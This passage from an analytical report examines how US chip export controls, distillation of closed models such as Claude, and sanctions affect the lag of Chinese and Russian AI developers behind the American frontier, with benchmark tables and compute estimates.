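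The effects of the earlier controls are hard to judge because model releases lag changes in chip supply. BIS stopped sales of the H800 in November 2023, but developers were still releasing models trained on it 13 months later (DeepSeek's V3) and 20 months later (Moonshot's K2). New chips also take time to affect releases. King allows three to six months for testing and commissioning after a data centre comes online, and training and release take further months. The models of 2024 therefore mostly reflect chips that developers bought before the 2023 rule.

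Stockpiles and loopholes also made the restrictions much weaker than they looked. By ChinaTalk's median estimates, China got over three times as much compute from smuggling and renting combined as from legal purchases. The record up to 2026 therefore shows the effect of leaky sanctions. Kimi K3 doesn't show that tight sanctions would have little effect, and enforcement may not be tight from now on.

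The timing of US chip rules is also not random. If officials tighten controls when Chinese models do well, as they may have after Kimi K3, a successful Chinese model will often come just before a new rule. The next models may then look worse simply because the previous one was unusually good. The measured lag also depends on the leading American models, so new American releases could account for much of the apparent widening in late 2026 even if Chinese developers lost no chips.

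Chip restrictions also do damage that release dates don't show. In the summer of 2025, Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported that the restrictions hurt most after training, when developers needed chips to serve users. Moonshot publicly admitted that K2 was very slow, and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid similar trouble. Moonshot's pause in K3 subscriptions a year later, reported in Semafor's *Demand for Chinese AI strains compute*, came from the same kind of shortage. The Mint article links the shortage to open weights, since a foreign company with Nvidia chips can run a Chinese model that its developer can't serve. A developer can therefore release models on schedule and still lose the customers and income that would have paid for the next one.

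### The case that controls work late

Supporters of the controls can accept that Chinese models did well until 2026 and still expect sanctions to work. They argue that the early rules left large gaps and that stockpiled chips and memory offset much of the rules' remaining effect. Now the foreign HBM is running out, the November rule restricts renting, and the hardware gap is growing. Nvidia's best chip is about seven times as fast as Huawei's on paper in 2026 and will be 17.5 times as fast in 2027, according to Epoch AI's figures.

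The lag formula partly supports this argument. Slower growth in compute widens the lag only gradually, and small changes are hard to distinguish from noise, so the effect should take several years to become visible after the first rule.

Supporters of chip controls could excuse almost any result by blaming stockpiles in 2024 and rented chips in 2026. Testing their argument requires a dated prediction. Moonshot and Alibaba depend on rented chips, so if BIS refuses most licences and enforces the rule, neither should be able to release a much larger flagship model on schedule in 2027. If they do so without a new source of chips, the case for controls becomes much weaker.

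### The case that controls speed up domestic substitution

Critics expect the controls to give Huawei customers it would not otherwise have. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that in 2024 Huawei made about 200,000 Ascend 910Bs, while Chinese buyers legally received about a million Nvidia chips. In 2026 Huawei may produce 1.5 million chips. More customers should also help Huawei improve its software, because developers who push Ascend chips to their limits find faults that it can fix. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but thinks the shift to Huawei could make China less vulnerable to foreign restrictions later. Tan adds that cloud controls may accelerate this shift, and that the United States can use them only once.

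Some of this growth depends on foreign components. The 910C used processor dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, and a good part of the 2026 output still relies on foreign HBM. It is unclear how much of the growth the controls caused. The Institute for Progress argues that Beijing would protect demand for domestic chips whatever Washington did, so American chip sales would add to China's compute without displacing Huawei's. This seems right while memory limits production, because Huawei can already sell every chip it can make. The argument is less convincing for software, because developers with plenty of Nvidia chips would have little reason to struggle with Huawei's CANN software.

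Replacing foreign chips with domestic ones is also slow. In an optimistic scenario from Epoch AI, China expands its production of high-bandwidth memory 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. That would be enough for many training runs of today's size and might make China nearly immune to further chip controls, but American companies would still have several times as much compute.

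The argument that controls slow Chinese developers is mainly about the next few years, while the argument that they encourage substitution with domestic chips is about the 2030s, so both could be right. The evidence on supply suggests that controls do slow Chinese developers in the late 2020s, probably by months rather than years for the best of them. The substitution argument is harder to settle, because nobody knows how good Huawei's chips would have become if Chinese developers had been free to buy foreign chips instead.

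## How much comes from copying the outputs of closed models

Chinese developers' technical reports attribute their progress mostly to published methods and their own engineering. American companies and officials say much of it comes from distillation, in which Chinese companies train their models on answers from Claude, GPT and other closed models. Who is right matters for a forecast because closed-model companies can cut off access to their models, while published methods will remain available.

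### How distillation works

In distillation, the more capable model is the *teacher* and the model being trained is the *student*. The developer collects problems, has the teacher solve them, and discards answers that are wrong or badly written. The developer then trains the student to predict the rest token by token, as in pretraining. If the developer can see the teacher's reasoning, the student learns to imitate that too.

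This saves compute because it replaces trial and error. In reinforcement learning the student has to write its own answers, and under DeepSeek's method it learns nothing from a problem if all of them are wrong. Take a problem that the student solves once in a thousand attempts. With 16 answers per problem, the number given in DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the chance of at least one correct answer is

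1 − 0.999¹⁶ ≈ 1.6%.

About 98% of the time, then, the student learns nothing from the 16 long answers it writes. A single correct solution from a teacher avoids this. It also gives the student something to learn at every token. Reinforcement learning gives one reward for the whole answer, and R1's reasoning on competition problems averaged 8,793 tokens.

Pretraining is much harder to replace with copied outputs. Most of its cost comes from running trillions of tokens through the model, which takes the same amount of computation per token whoever wrote the text. Buying the 15.5 trillion tokens used to pretrain Kimi K2 from a closed model would also cost $775 million at $50 per million output tokens, the price of Claude Fable in Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). At that price, the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to train its distilled models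 would cost about $350,000 for about 7 billion tokens, even if every example were as long as R1's average reasoning on competition problems.

### Reinforcement learning against distillation in the R1 paper

DeepSeek tested both approaches on the same base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. It gave one copy more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems. It trained the other on the 800,000 examples, which it had generated with R1, and gave it no reinforcement learning. These are the results in per cent, with R1's own scores for comparison:

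| Test | Reinforcement learning only | Trained on R1's outputs | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

The distilled copy did better on every test and probably took much less compute to train. If DeepSeek used the same settings as for R1-Zero, the first copy had to generate more than five million answers of its own. The comparison leaves out the compute used to build R1, so it shows what a follower saves when someone else has already built the teacher model.

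The distilled Qwen model closes 78% of the gap between the first copy and R1 on the AIME, but only 43% on GPQA-Diamond. A likely reason is that a small model can copy a way of working more easily than it can store everything a much larger model knows. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Its scores fit this explanation, since it did worse than the Qwen model on the AIME (70.0%) but better on GPQA-Diamond (65.2%).

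### Whether a student can pass its teacher

None of the six students that DeepSeek released beat R1 on any of these tests. Reinforcement learning can improve a student further. The DeepScaleR group used it to raise the smallest student's score on the 2024 AIME from 28.9% to 43%, still far below R1's. A student could in principle surpass its teacher this way, but the developer would then have to do the trial and error that distillation had spared it. DeepSeek similarly concludes that distillation is cheap and effective, but that going beyond what models can already do may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

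Another experiment in the paper bears on whether a lab that is catching up needs to train on a stronger model's outputs at all. The text used to train recent base models may already contain answers written by reasoning models, so DeepSeek used an older model, Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own tuned version. On the 2025 competition, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%.

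So a model can learn to reason without examples of reasoning to copy, at least at a modest level. DeepSeek had an interest in showing this, since OpenAI had accused it of copying, but others can repeat the experiment with public weights. DeepSeek also reports that its early attempts to train two other small models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, with reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve their AIME results. Developers with weak base models therefore probably need a stronger model's outputs to train on more than DeepSeek or Moonshot does.

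### What American companies and agencies allege

In 2025, after R1 came out, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). TechInformed reports that in a memo to a House committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of continuing to "free-ride" on the work of American laboratories.

On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of making more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax and over 3.4 million to Moonshot, which leaves very few for DeepSeek. In June, it told two senators that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. Anthropic's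 threat report of 10 September, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), led the press to report much larger figures. The September rows below come from Exame and from Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*.

| Anthropic's statement | Developer | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Before the statement | Over 16 million |
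| June 2026 | Alibaba | April to June | 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12 million |

The September figures add up to more than 186 million. The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods but different numbers of accounts, about 25,000 in June and 3,500 in September. They may describe different operations, or Anthropic may have changed how it attributes traffic, so it is safer not to add them.

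Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as their own, and kept some of the exchanges for training. If this is true, a test run through a developer's own service might partly measure Claude. Evaluators can avoid this by running the downloaded weights on separate hardware.

The US government has gone further than the companies. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory, announced in NSA's *News & Highlights* (2026), that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to MeriTalk, the advisory alleged that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of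 the companies' development strategy. The agencies also think the Chinese government probably knows about the distillation.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

The most specific government accusation came in July 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, according to the Russian news site The Insider. He cited information held by the US government. Users had already noticed K3 calling itself Claude, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that it did so in a significant share of the answers he analysed.

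That suggests that K3's training data contained text written by Claude, but it doesn't show how the text got there. Many of Claude's answers are posted on the web, and Anthropic itself says that another Chinese company, SenseTime, bought Claude transcripts from data vendors. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers objected to the lack of evidence for the White House's claim and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. The objection about innovation has some force, because K3's linear attention and its way of balancing experts are visible in the published design, and Moonshot couldn't have got them by copying Claude's answers to customers.

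The dates also limit how much Fable could have contributed. Moonshot announced K3 only 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5. Moonshot must have finished or nearly finished pretraining the 2.8-trillion-parameter model by the time Fable 5 came out, so it could have used Fable's outputs only in the last weeks of post-training. It could have used older Claude models for longer, and most of the customer requests it allegedly passed on went to Anthropic's Opus models. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class, and doesn't name the company in its overview. So if Moonshot did copy Claude, it probably copied a weaker model than Fable for most of that time.

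China's Commerce Ministry said the accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* reports that a Chinese embassy spokesperson called the September advisory a "deliberate attack". These denials don't address particular accounts or models. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's attribution, because the traffic records are private.

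The accusers have their own interests at stake. Anthropic competes with these companies, whose models are much cheaper, and has long supported export controls. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic presented its February findings as relevant to those controls. It also notes that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over its own training data. The settlement weakens Anthropic's moral position but is little evidence about whether its counts are right. The White House first made its general accusation in an April memo, a few weeks before President Trump was due in Beijing to seek economic concessions, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the memo as an effort to keep access to AI in line with American interests.

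Anthropic also has a reason not to exaggerate, since by reporting 151 million exchanges in three months it admits that its defences failed for a long time. Large-scale distillation seems likely, but that does not establish how much the Chinese models gained from it.

### What the counts imply about capability

The alleged volumes are large enough to matter for post-training. Moonshot's 23 million exchanges are 29 times the number of examples that DeepSeek used to distil R1, though the units aren't quite the same because an exchange may be just one step in a long agent task. The volumes are far too small to have replaced pretraining. If each of the 186 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens (an assumption for illustration), the total would be about 370 billion tokens, or about 1% of the text that DeepSeek used to pretrain V4 Pro alone. The agencies' figure of billions of tokens would be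 an even smaller share. The agencies' word "core" is therefore hard to reconcile with where these companies spend most of their compute, though it could fairly describe some companies' post-training.

A count of exchanges doesn't measure how much capability the developer gained, because it leaves out how many answers the developer kept and whether training on them worked better than the alternatives. Some of the traffic also wasn't distillation in the strict sense. Exame reports Anthropic's claim that Alibaba also used Claude for research on reinforcement learning and model architecture.

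The lag formula gives a rough idea of the stakes. Pretraining accounted for about 85% of the operations behind R1. If a teacher had made all the rest unnecessary, the saving of 15% would have been worth

ln(1 / 0.85) / 2.708 ≈ 0.06 years,

or less than a month of lag. Developers have since put more compute into reinforcement learning. If post-training took half of the total, the same calculation would give about three months. Both figures could be too low, because the first Qwen copy in DeepSeek's experiment was still far behind the distilled one after 10,000 steps, and because a leader's answers can reveal something about methods it hasn't published. Still, they suggest that distillation shortens the lag of the best Chinese developers by a few months at most. A company with a poor base model and little experience of reinforcement learning would gain more.

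### What happens when access closes

A developer can't distil a model until it has access to it, so a follower that relies on distillation has to wait for the leader's releases. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, according to TechInformed. As an invented example, suppose a follower needs three months to collect answers and train on them, and its model ends up three points below the original on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 26 days of frontier progress per point, that gap adds another 2.6 months, so the follower is about 5.6 months behind when it releases its model. It can shorten such a lag only by working faster, copying more accurately or adding progress of its own.

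Access to closed models has already narrowed. Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic now shows only a summary of Claude's reasoning by default, which makes the answers less useful for training other models. It may also ask accounts in restricted countries, including China, Russia and Iran, for proof of identity. One of Reuters' sources partly blamed such defences for the late release of GLM-5.5.

In Gan's formula, a follower's long-run gap is (v − a)/δ, where v is the leader's speed, a is the follower's own speed and δ is the monthly borrowing rate. With invented values of 1, 0.7 and 0.06, the gap is five months. If closing access halves δ, the gap eventually doubles to ten months, but after a year it has grown only to about 6.5. A forecaster who saw no clear change in the first year could wrongly conclude that access hadn't mattered.

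Training on the outputs of open-weight models is the legal alternative to copying closed ones. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, and also published six models distilled from it. A developer that runs an open-weight model on its own chips can see all of the model's reasoning, and no one can cut off its access. It can also train on the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token, which contain more information than the finished text. However, Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models are four to six months behind the frontier, and a model distilled from another is usually less capable than the original.

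This substitute is less useful to China's leading developers, because most of the best open-weight models are their own. It is much more useful to countries without such developers. But if Alibaba or Moonshot improved its models with Claude's answers, anyone who downloads those models has benefited from Claude too. Closing access to Claude could then slow the improvement of the open-weight models those countries depend on, even though they never had Claude accounts.

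## Russia, Iran and North Korea

Russian developers can download the same papers and weights as Chinese ones, but they have far fewer chips and no domestic AI chip industry. Sber (Sberbank), a state-controlled bank, trains its GigaChat models from scratch, while most other Russian developers adapt existing models from Alibaba's Qwen family.

Russia's parliament passed an act in July 2026 that distinguishes "sovereign" AI models from "national" ones. A model is "sovereign" if a Russian company controls every stage of its development and use, and "national" if it contains foreign components available as open source, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026). The act took effect on 1 September, with some parts deferred until March 2027, according to Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence*. UNITED24 Media's *Inside Russia's "Sovereign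 AI" Plan* (2026) reports that Rosneft, Russia's largest oil company, had questioned in April whether either kind of model was feasible.

These are the main models. The compute figures use the 6 × N × D rule, and for T-pro they cover only the adaptation:

| Model | Developer | Starting point | Parameters, total / per token | Training text | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat-A3B | Sber | Scratch | 20 billion / 3.3 billion | 9.5 trillion tokens | 1.9 × 10²³ |
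| GigaChat 3 Ultra | Sber | Scratch | 702 billion / 36 billion | About 14 trillion tokens | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | Sber | Scratch | 432 billion / 28 billion | Unknown | Unknown |
| T-pro 2.0 | T-Bank | Qwen3-32B | 32 billion / 32 billion | 40 billion tokens | 7.7 × 10²¹ |
| Cotype | MTS | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion / 32 billion | Unknown | Unknown |
| Alice AI LLM | Yandex | Qwen3-235B | 235 billion / 22 billion | Unknown | Unknown |

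### Training GigaChat from scratch

*GigaChat Family* (2025) describes GigaChat-A3B, a small open model from Sber. Training it took about as many operations as training Yandex's YaLM 100B did in 2022, but used 30 times as much text and a thirtieth of the parameters per token. In the developers' own tests, the newer of its two chat versions answered 69% of Russian factual questions correctly, against 37% for Qwen2.5-7B. It scored slightly lower than Qwen on a Russian test of general knowledge (60% against 63%) and much lower on programming (38% against 85%).

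On MERA, a collection of Russian-language tests, GigaChat-A3B scored 51% and a version of Qwen2.5-7B adapted to Russian scored 54%. The Qwen model uses about twice as many parameters per token, which gives it an advantage. But if an adapted foreign model does better in Russian, a company needs a reason other than Russian performance to train its own. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 417*, thought the GigaChat models would have trouble competing with other small open-weight models.

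Sber then released a much larger model, GigaChat 3 Ultra, as a preview in November 2025. Sber's *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning* describes the model as "inspired by DeepSeek V3" but trained from scratch. It uses a mixture of experts and DeepSeek's compressed attention memory. The Moscow Times' *Russian AI struggles in its own language* (January 2025) had already described DeepSeek's code as the basis for an earlier model, GigaChat MAX. Both accounts can be right, because a developer can build a network from published code and still train all the parameters itself. GigaChat 3 Ultra also differs in size from DeepSeek-V3, so it can't simply be a renamed copy.

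A software directory's listing, SourceForge's *GigaChat 3 Ultra*, puts the training text at 14 trillion tokens. If that is right, training took

6 × (3.6 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations,

or about nine tenths of what DeepSeek needed to pretrain V3 a year earlier. Sber also says that it used about 5.5 trillion tokens of synthetic text. If foreign open-weight models wrote much of that, GigaChat depends on distillation even though it contains no foreign weights.

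The preview was weaker than Sber suggested at launch, when the company announced that it ranked first on MERA. In Sber's *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, which describes the next version, the preview averages 43.6 points on four sets of head-to-head comparisons, while DeepSeek's V3 of March 2025 averages 74.4. Version 3.1, from March 2026, averages 81.6. On the 11 ordinary tests with results for both models, version 3.1 averages 66.6% and the DeepSeek model 64.8%.

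By its own measurements, Sber had matched a year-old DeepSeek model using about as much compute. This is an achievement under sanctions, and it suggests that DeepSeek's published methods transfer well, but also that Sber's methods were about a year old. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer with current methods would have needed about a third of DeepSeek's compute. In the lag formula, a one-year delay in methods adds about five months.

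Sber launched GigaChat 3.5 Ultra in July 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Sber launches GigaChat 3.5 Ultra as open source AI*). The model is about 40% smaller than its predecessor, and some of its layers use linear attention, as in Moonshot's Kimi K3. Under Sber's published instructions, version 3.1 runs on 16 chips and version 3.5 on eight, which matters in a country where chips are hard to buy. Sber has also released checkpoints saved during training, so outsiders can test its claim that it trained the model from scratch.

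Sber's *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* compares the model with DeepSeek V3.2, from December 2025. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Test | GigaChat 3.1 Ultra | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 8.6 | 42.6 | 44.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (tasks on a command line) | 9.0 | 13.5 | 29.2 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 83.0 | 86.0 | 91.4 |
| MERA, text tasks | 71.2 | 67.3 | 61.7 |
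| Average of all 15 tests | 46.2 | 60.1 | 61.0 |

Before post-training, Sber's model outscores DeepSeek's by an average of 0.8 points in general knowledge, 3.0 in mathematics and 6.3 in code. Its remaining weakness is mostly in long tasks, which depend on post-training. Sber describes online reinforcement learning as the main addition to version 3.5. Sber added it to this flagship model about 18 months after DeepSeek published the training method for R1. ByteDance and Tsinghua University had improved on that method within two months of its publication. Sber had offered a reasoning mode on its website since 2025, so it may have used similar methods there earlier.

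The table puts Sber seven months behind DeepSeek. The best Chinese models of late 2025 were six or seven months behind the American frontier, so Sber would be at least 13 months behind it. The true lag is probably larger, because the table uses the version of DeepSeek V3.2 that answers without lengthy reasoning. The lag formula gives 2.3 years if GigaChat 3 Ultra is compared with Grok 4 and Sber's methods are assumed to be a year old. But the formula greatly overstated DeepSeek's lag, so a range of one to two years seems reasonable.

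In November 2026 Sber released GigaChat 4, which can work on a task for several hours and take in a million tokens of text. According to CNews' *Сбербанк представил GigaChat 4* (2026), Sber compared it with five open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3. GigaChat 4 scored highest in Russian conversation, with 86 points against 82 for Qwen 3.5, and matched DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Mistral Large 4 on agent tasks. The comparison leaves out every closed model and Kimi K3, which had the highest score of any Chinese model on the Epoch Capabilities Index that September. It therefore only ranks GigaChat 4 among open-weight models, and because all the results are Sber's own, an outside test could change that ranking considerably.

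### Adapting Qwen

*T-pro 2.0* (2025), from the Russian online bank T-Bank, describes the second route in unusual detail. T-Bank started from Qwen3-32B, which splits many Russian words into several tokens, making answers in Russian slower and more expensive. To reduce this splitting, T-Bank replaced 34,000 rarely used tokens with Cyrillic ones. Across Wikipedia pages in eight languages with Cyrillic alphabets, the average fell from 3.63 tokens per word to 2.71.

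T-Bank then trained the model on 40 billion tokens of instructions and answers, about half of them in Russian. A larger Qwen model had rewritten all the answers. Next, T-Bank trained it on about 500,000 selected examples. For most of these, Qwen3-235B or DeepSeek-V3 generated eight answers, and a separate model helped pick the best. In the last stage, T-pro generated 16 answers to each of 100,000 instructions and was trained towards the best answer and away from the worst. T-Bank thus used open-weight models both as a starting point and to produce training answers.

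The main adaptation run took about

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 7.7 × 10²¹ operations,

or about 1/390 of the compute behind GigaChat 3 Ultra. Generating the teachers' answers and the later stages add something to this, but not enough to change the comparison.

T-Bank tested the result on Russian versions of well-known benchmarks. The scores are in per cent:

| Test | T-pro 2.0 | Qwen3-32B | GigaChat 2 Max | YandexGPT 5 Pro | GPT-4o |
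|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 70.4 | 70.6 | 10.2 | 6.2 | 9.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 59.1 | 60.6 | 47.5 | 35.4 | 51.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 56.3 | 53.7 | 27.2 | 26.5 | 13.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 69.7 | 67.7 | 64.9 | 60.4 | 71.4 |
| Arena Hard (conversation) | 91.1 | 84.0 | 61.4 | 19.1 | 85.1 |

T-pro is about as good at reasoning as Qwen, the model it was built from, and better at conversation in Russian. Nearly all of its mathematical ability came from Qwen. The large gap between T-pro and GigaChat 2 Max is weaker evidence about Russian engineering than it seems, because T-pro and Qwen can reason at length before answering and the other three models in the table could not. GigaChat 2 Max was roughly as good as GPT-4o at mathematics and science. T-Bank, which developed T-pro, also competes with Sber and Yandex, and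 the conversations were judged by a DeepSeek model, which may have favoured T-pro because it was trained partly on DeepSeek's answers.

T-Bank also made T-pro more efficient to run. A small helper network predicts several tokens at a time and T-pro checks them together, which makes T-pro 1.85 times as fast in standard mode. Because Russian text also takes fewer tokens, the same chip can serve roughly 2.5 times as much.

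Other companies have taken the same route but documented it less. bne IntelliNews reports that the exile newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe tested the main models from Yandex, T-Bank, MTS and the online retailer Wildberries and concluded that all of them build on Qwen. MTS's Cotype uses Qwen2.5-32B. It is unclear how much text MTS added in training or which chips it used.

The Lithuanian outlet Respublica reported that in July 2026 Sber's head, German Gref, accused Yandex of merely fine-tuning Qwen to make YandexGPT 5, and that Yandex denied it. Yet Yandex's documentation describes starting one training pipeline from the weights of Qwen2.5-32B, and its Alice AI model from those of Qwen3-235B. The disagreement may be over whether putting a finished model through one's own full training cycle counts as fine-tuning. Yandex can also train without foreign weights, at least at small scale, as T-Bank's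 developers list the 8-billion-parameter YandexGPT-5-Lite as fully pretrained.

If Gref is right that YandexGPT 5 started from Qwen, its low scores in T-Bank's table show that this does not guarantee a good model. Adapting a model can damage its original abilities, and Yandex may have had other goals, such as lower running costs.

Yandex says that starting Alice from Qwen's weights cut the time for a full training cycle by an order of magnitude. At the growth rates in the lag formula, ten times as much effective compute corresponds to about ten months of lag. The saving comes only once for each base model, so to improve again with as little training, Yandex needs Alibaba to release a better one.

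Russian customers also use foreign models directly. In the first half of 2026, Yandex's own models processed 54% of the tokens on its cloud platform for businesses, Qwen 21.2%, DeepSeek 13.5% and an open-weight OpenAI model 7.5%, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). Qwen and DeepSeek together account for about 35%, but the share that depends on Chinese weights is higher because some of Yandex's models started from Qwen. In January 2025, Sber's developers had called the most popular Qwen model nearly unusable in Russian, according to The Moscow Times, but this evidently did not deter Yandex's customers for long.

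### Results from outside the companies

There is little independent evidence on Russian models, and most of it is unfavourable. In about December 2025 the best Russian model ranked 25th on the Russian-language version of Arena, behind older versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima. Conversation in Russian should be the test that most favours Russian developers, but the ranking may not have included GigaChat 3 Ultra, which had only just come out.

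A later result looks similar but is less independent, because Sber's team submitted it and the MERA paper's lead author also supervised the research for *GigaChat Family*. MERA's *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026) lists that model in 22nd place with 71.2%. Its preview had scored only 68.3% when Sber claimed first place four months earlier, so either other models improved quickly or Sber was counting only some of them.

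Novaya Gazeta Europe found that GigaChat could not solve fairly basic tasks. This result is hard to compare with Sber's scores without knowing the tasks and the exact version tested. Sber executive Alexander Vedyakhin conceded that the sovereign models the company offers to friendly countries would at first be slower and "in some areas not as smart as" Anthropic's, xAI's or DeepSeek's, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia says its AI lacks the brains but excels at traditional values*.

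None of these results can be converted into months, so the estimate of one to two years for Sber is still based mainly on Sber's own tests.

### How many chips Russia has

Russia's chip stock can only be estimated indirectly, and the training of Sber's GigaChat 3 Ultra gives a minimum. If Sber's hardware ran at 35% of its 16-bit peak, as DeepSeek's did, training took about 2.4 million H100-hours, equivalent to 1,000 H100s running for 100 days. Sber also listed 32 H100s as the hardware for its MERA test. Russia has been under an embargo on these chips since 2022, so Sber presumably got them through intermediaries or used machines abroad.

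Imports suggest a higher figure. bne IntelliNews also cites a Novaya Gazeta Europe estimate that unofficial imports were thousands of servers in 2024 and dozens in 2026. If "thousands" means 2,000 to 5,000 and each server held eight chips, Russia would have received 16,000 to 40,000 AI chips in 2024. Many were probably weaker than an H100, but imports in other years added to the total. A stock of 10,000 to 50,000 H100-equivalents is therefore plausible, but it is only a guess. China has 1.8 million, excluding rentals, or 36 to 180 times as many.

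According to the Wall Street Journal's analysis of United Nations data, Russia's official imports of graphics processors and other chips essential for AI were 84% below their pre-war level in 2024. China and Hong Kong supplied 92% of these imports, up from about 22% in 2021. bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* (2026) reports that Nvidia's A4000 is the most widely used graphics card among surveyed Russian companies. The A4000 is a workstation card with 16 gigabytes of memory, so a company would need at least three to hold T-pro at one byte per parameter.

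Chinese chips are the obvious alternative. At the start of 2025, President Putin ordered the government and Sberbank to work with China on AI research. But Chinese chipmakers serve domestic customers first, and bne IntelliNews describes Russian companies waiting for years. Huawei can already sell all the AI chips it makes, so Russia is competing for them with Alibaba and DeepSeek.

Russia is further than China from making its own advanced chips. Russian chipmakers hope to produce 28-nanometre chips domestically by 2030, while China's SMIC already makes far denser chips for Huawei. The Russian designer Baikal expects to launch AI accelerators in about 2029 or 2030.

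### Sanctions and the other causes

Chip sanctions, the invasion of Ukraine and a wave of emigration from Russia all came in 2022, so their effects are hard to separate by date. It is more useful to compare the hardware Russian companies could afford with the hardware they could obtain.

They can't afford much by American standards. Their combined budget for AI hardware is $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion, while Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta plan capital spending of $635 billion to $725 billion for 2026. Mironenko's *How Russia is losing the AI race* puts the price of an advanced chip at $30,000 to $40,000, before the extra cost of unofficial imports. If the budget covers one year and half of it goes on buildings, networks and other equipment, the other half would buy 19,000 to 42,000 chips at those prices.

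This is close to the estimate for 2024 imports. That year, lack of money may have limited Russian developers almost as much as sanctions did. In 2026, dozens of servers would contain only a few hundred chips, a few per cent of what the same money could buy in an open market. If the import figures are right, sanctions now limit Russian developers more than lack of money does.

There is some reason to doubt that Russia has lost its supply of graphics processors. Their use in Russian clouds grew by 507% in the year to the first half of 2026, although companies could have managed that by using existing chips more intensively or by buying weaker ones. Electricity is another limit, because utilities in the Moscow region, where most of the developers are based, are refusing to connect new data centres.

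Comparing Russia with South Korea, which is not under sanctions, gives a partial check on how much sanctions explain. LG, which can buy Nvidia's chips, trained K-EXAONE with about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, while Sber appears to have used twice as many for GigaChat 3 Ultra. Naver, another South Korean company, also used a Qwen component. Russian companies might well have adapted Qwen even without sanctions, because it is cheap and good.

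Russia has also lost many of the people who could build better models. Officials estimate that at least 100,000 IT specialists left in 2022 and did not return. Anna Fedosova, a former Russian tech worker now in Prague, told the Wall Street Journal that 70% to 80% of the most talented AI workers had left. Her figure is an impression, and émigrés may overestimate the loss. Some of Yandex's language-model staff did leave for foreign companies, including OpenAI, according to one of Mironenko's sources. Jobs abroad also paid far more, so some people would have left without the war. The loss should slow the adoption of published methods, which would fit Sber's apparent one-year delay.

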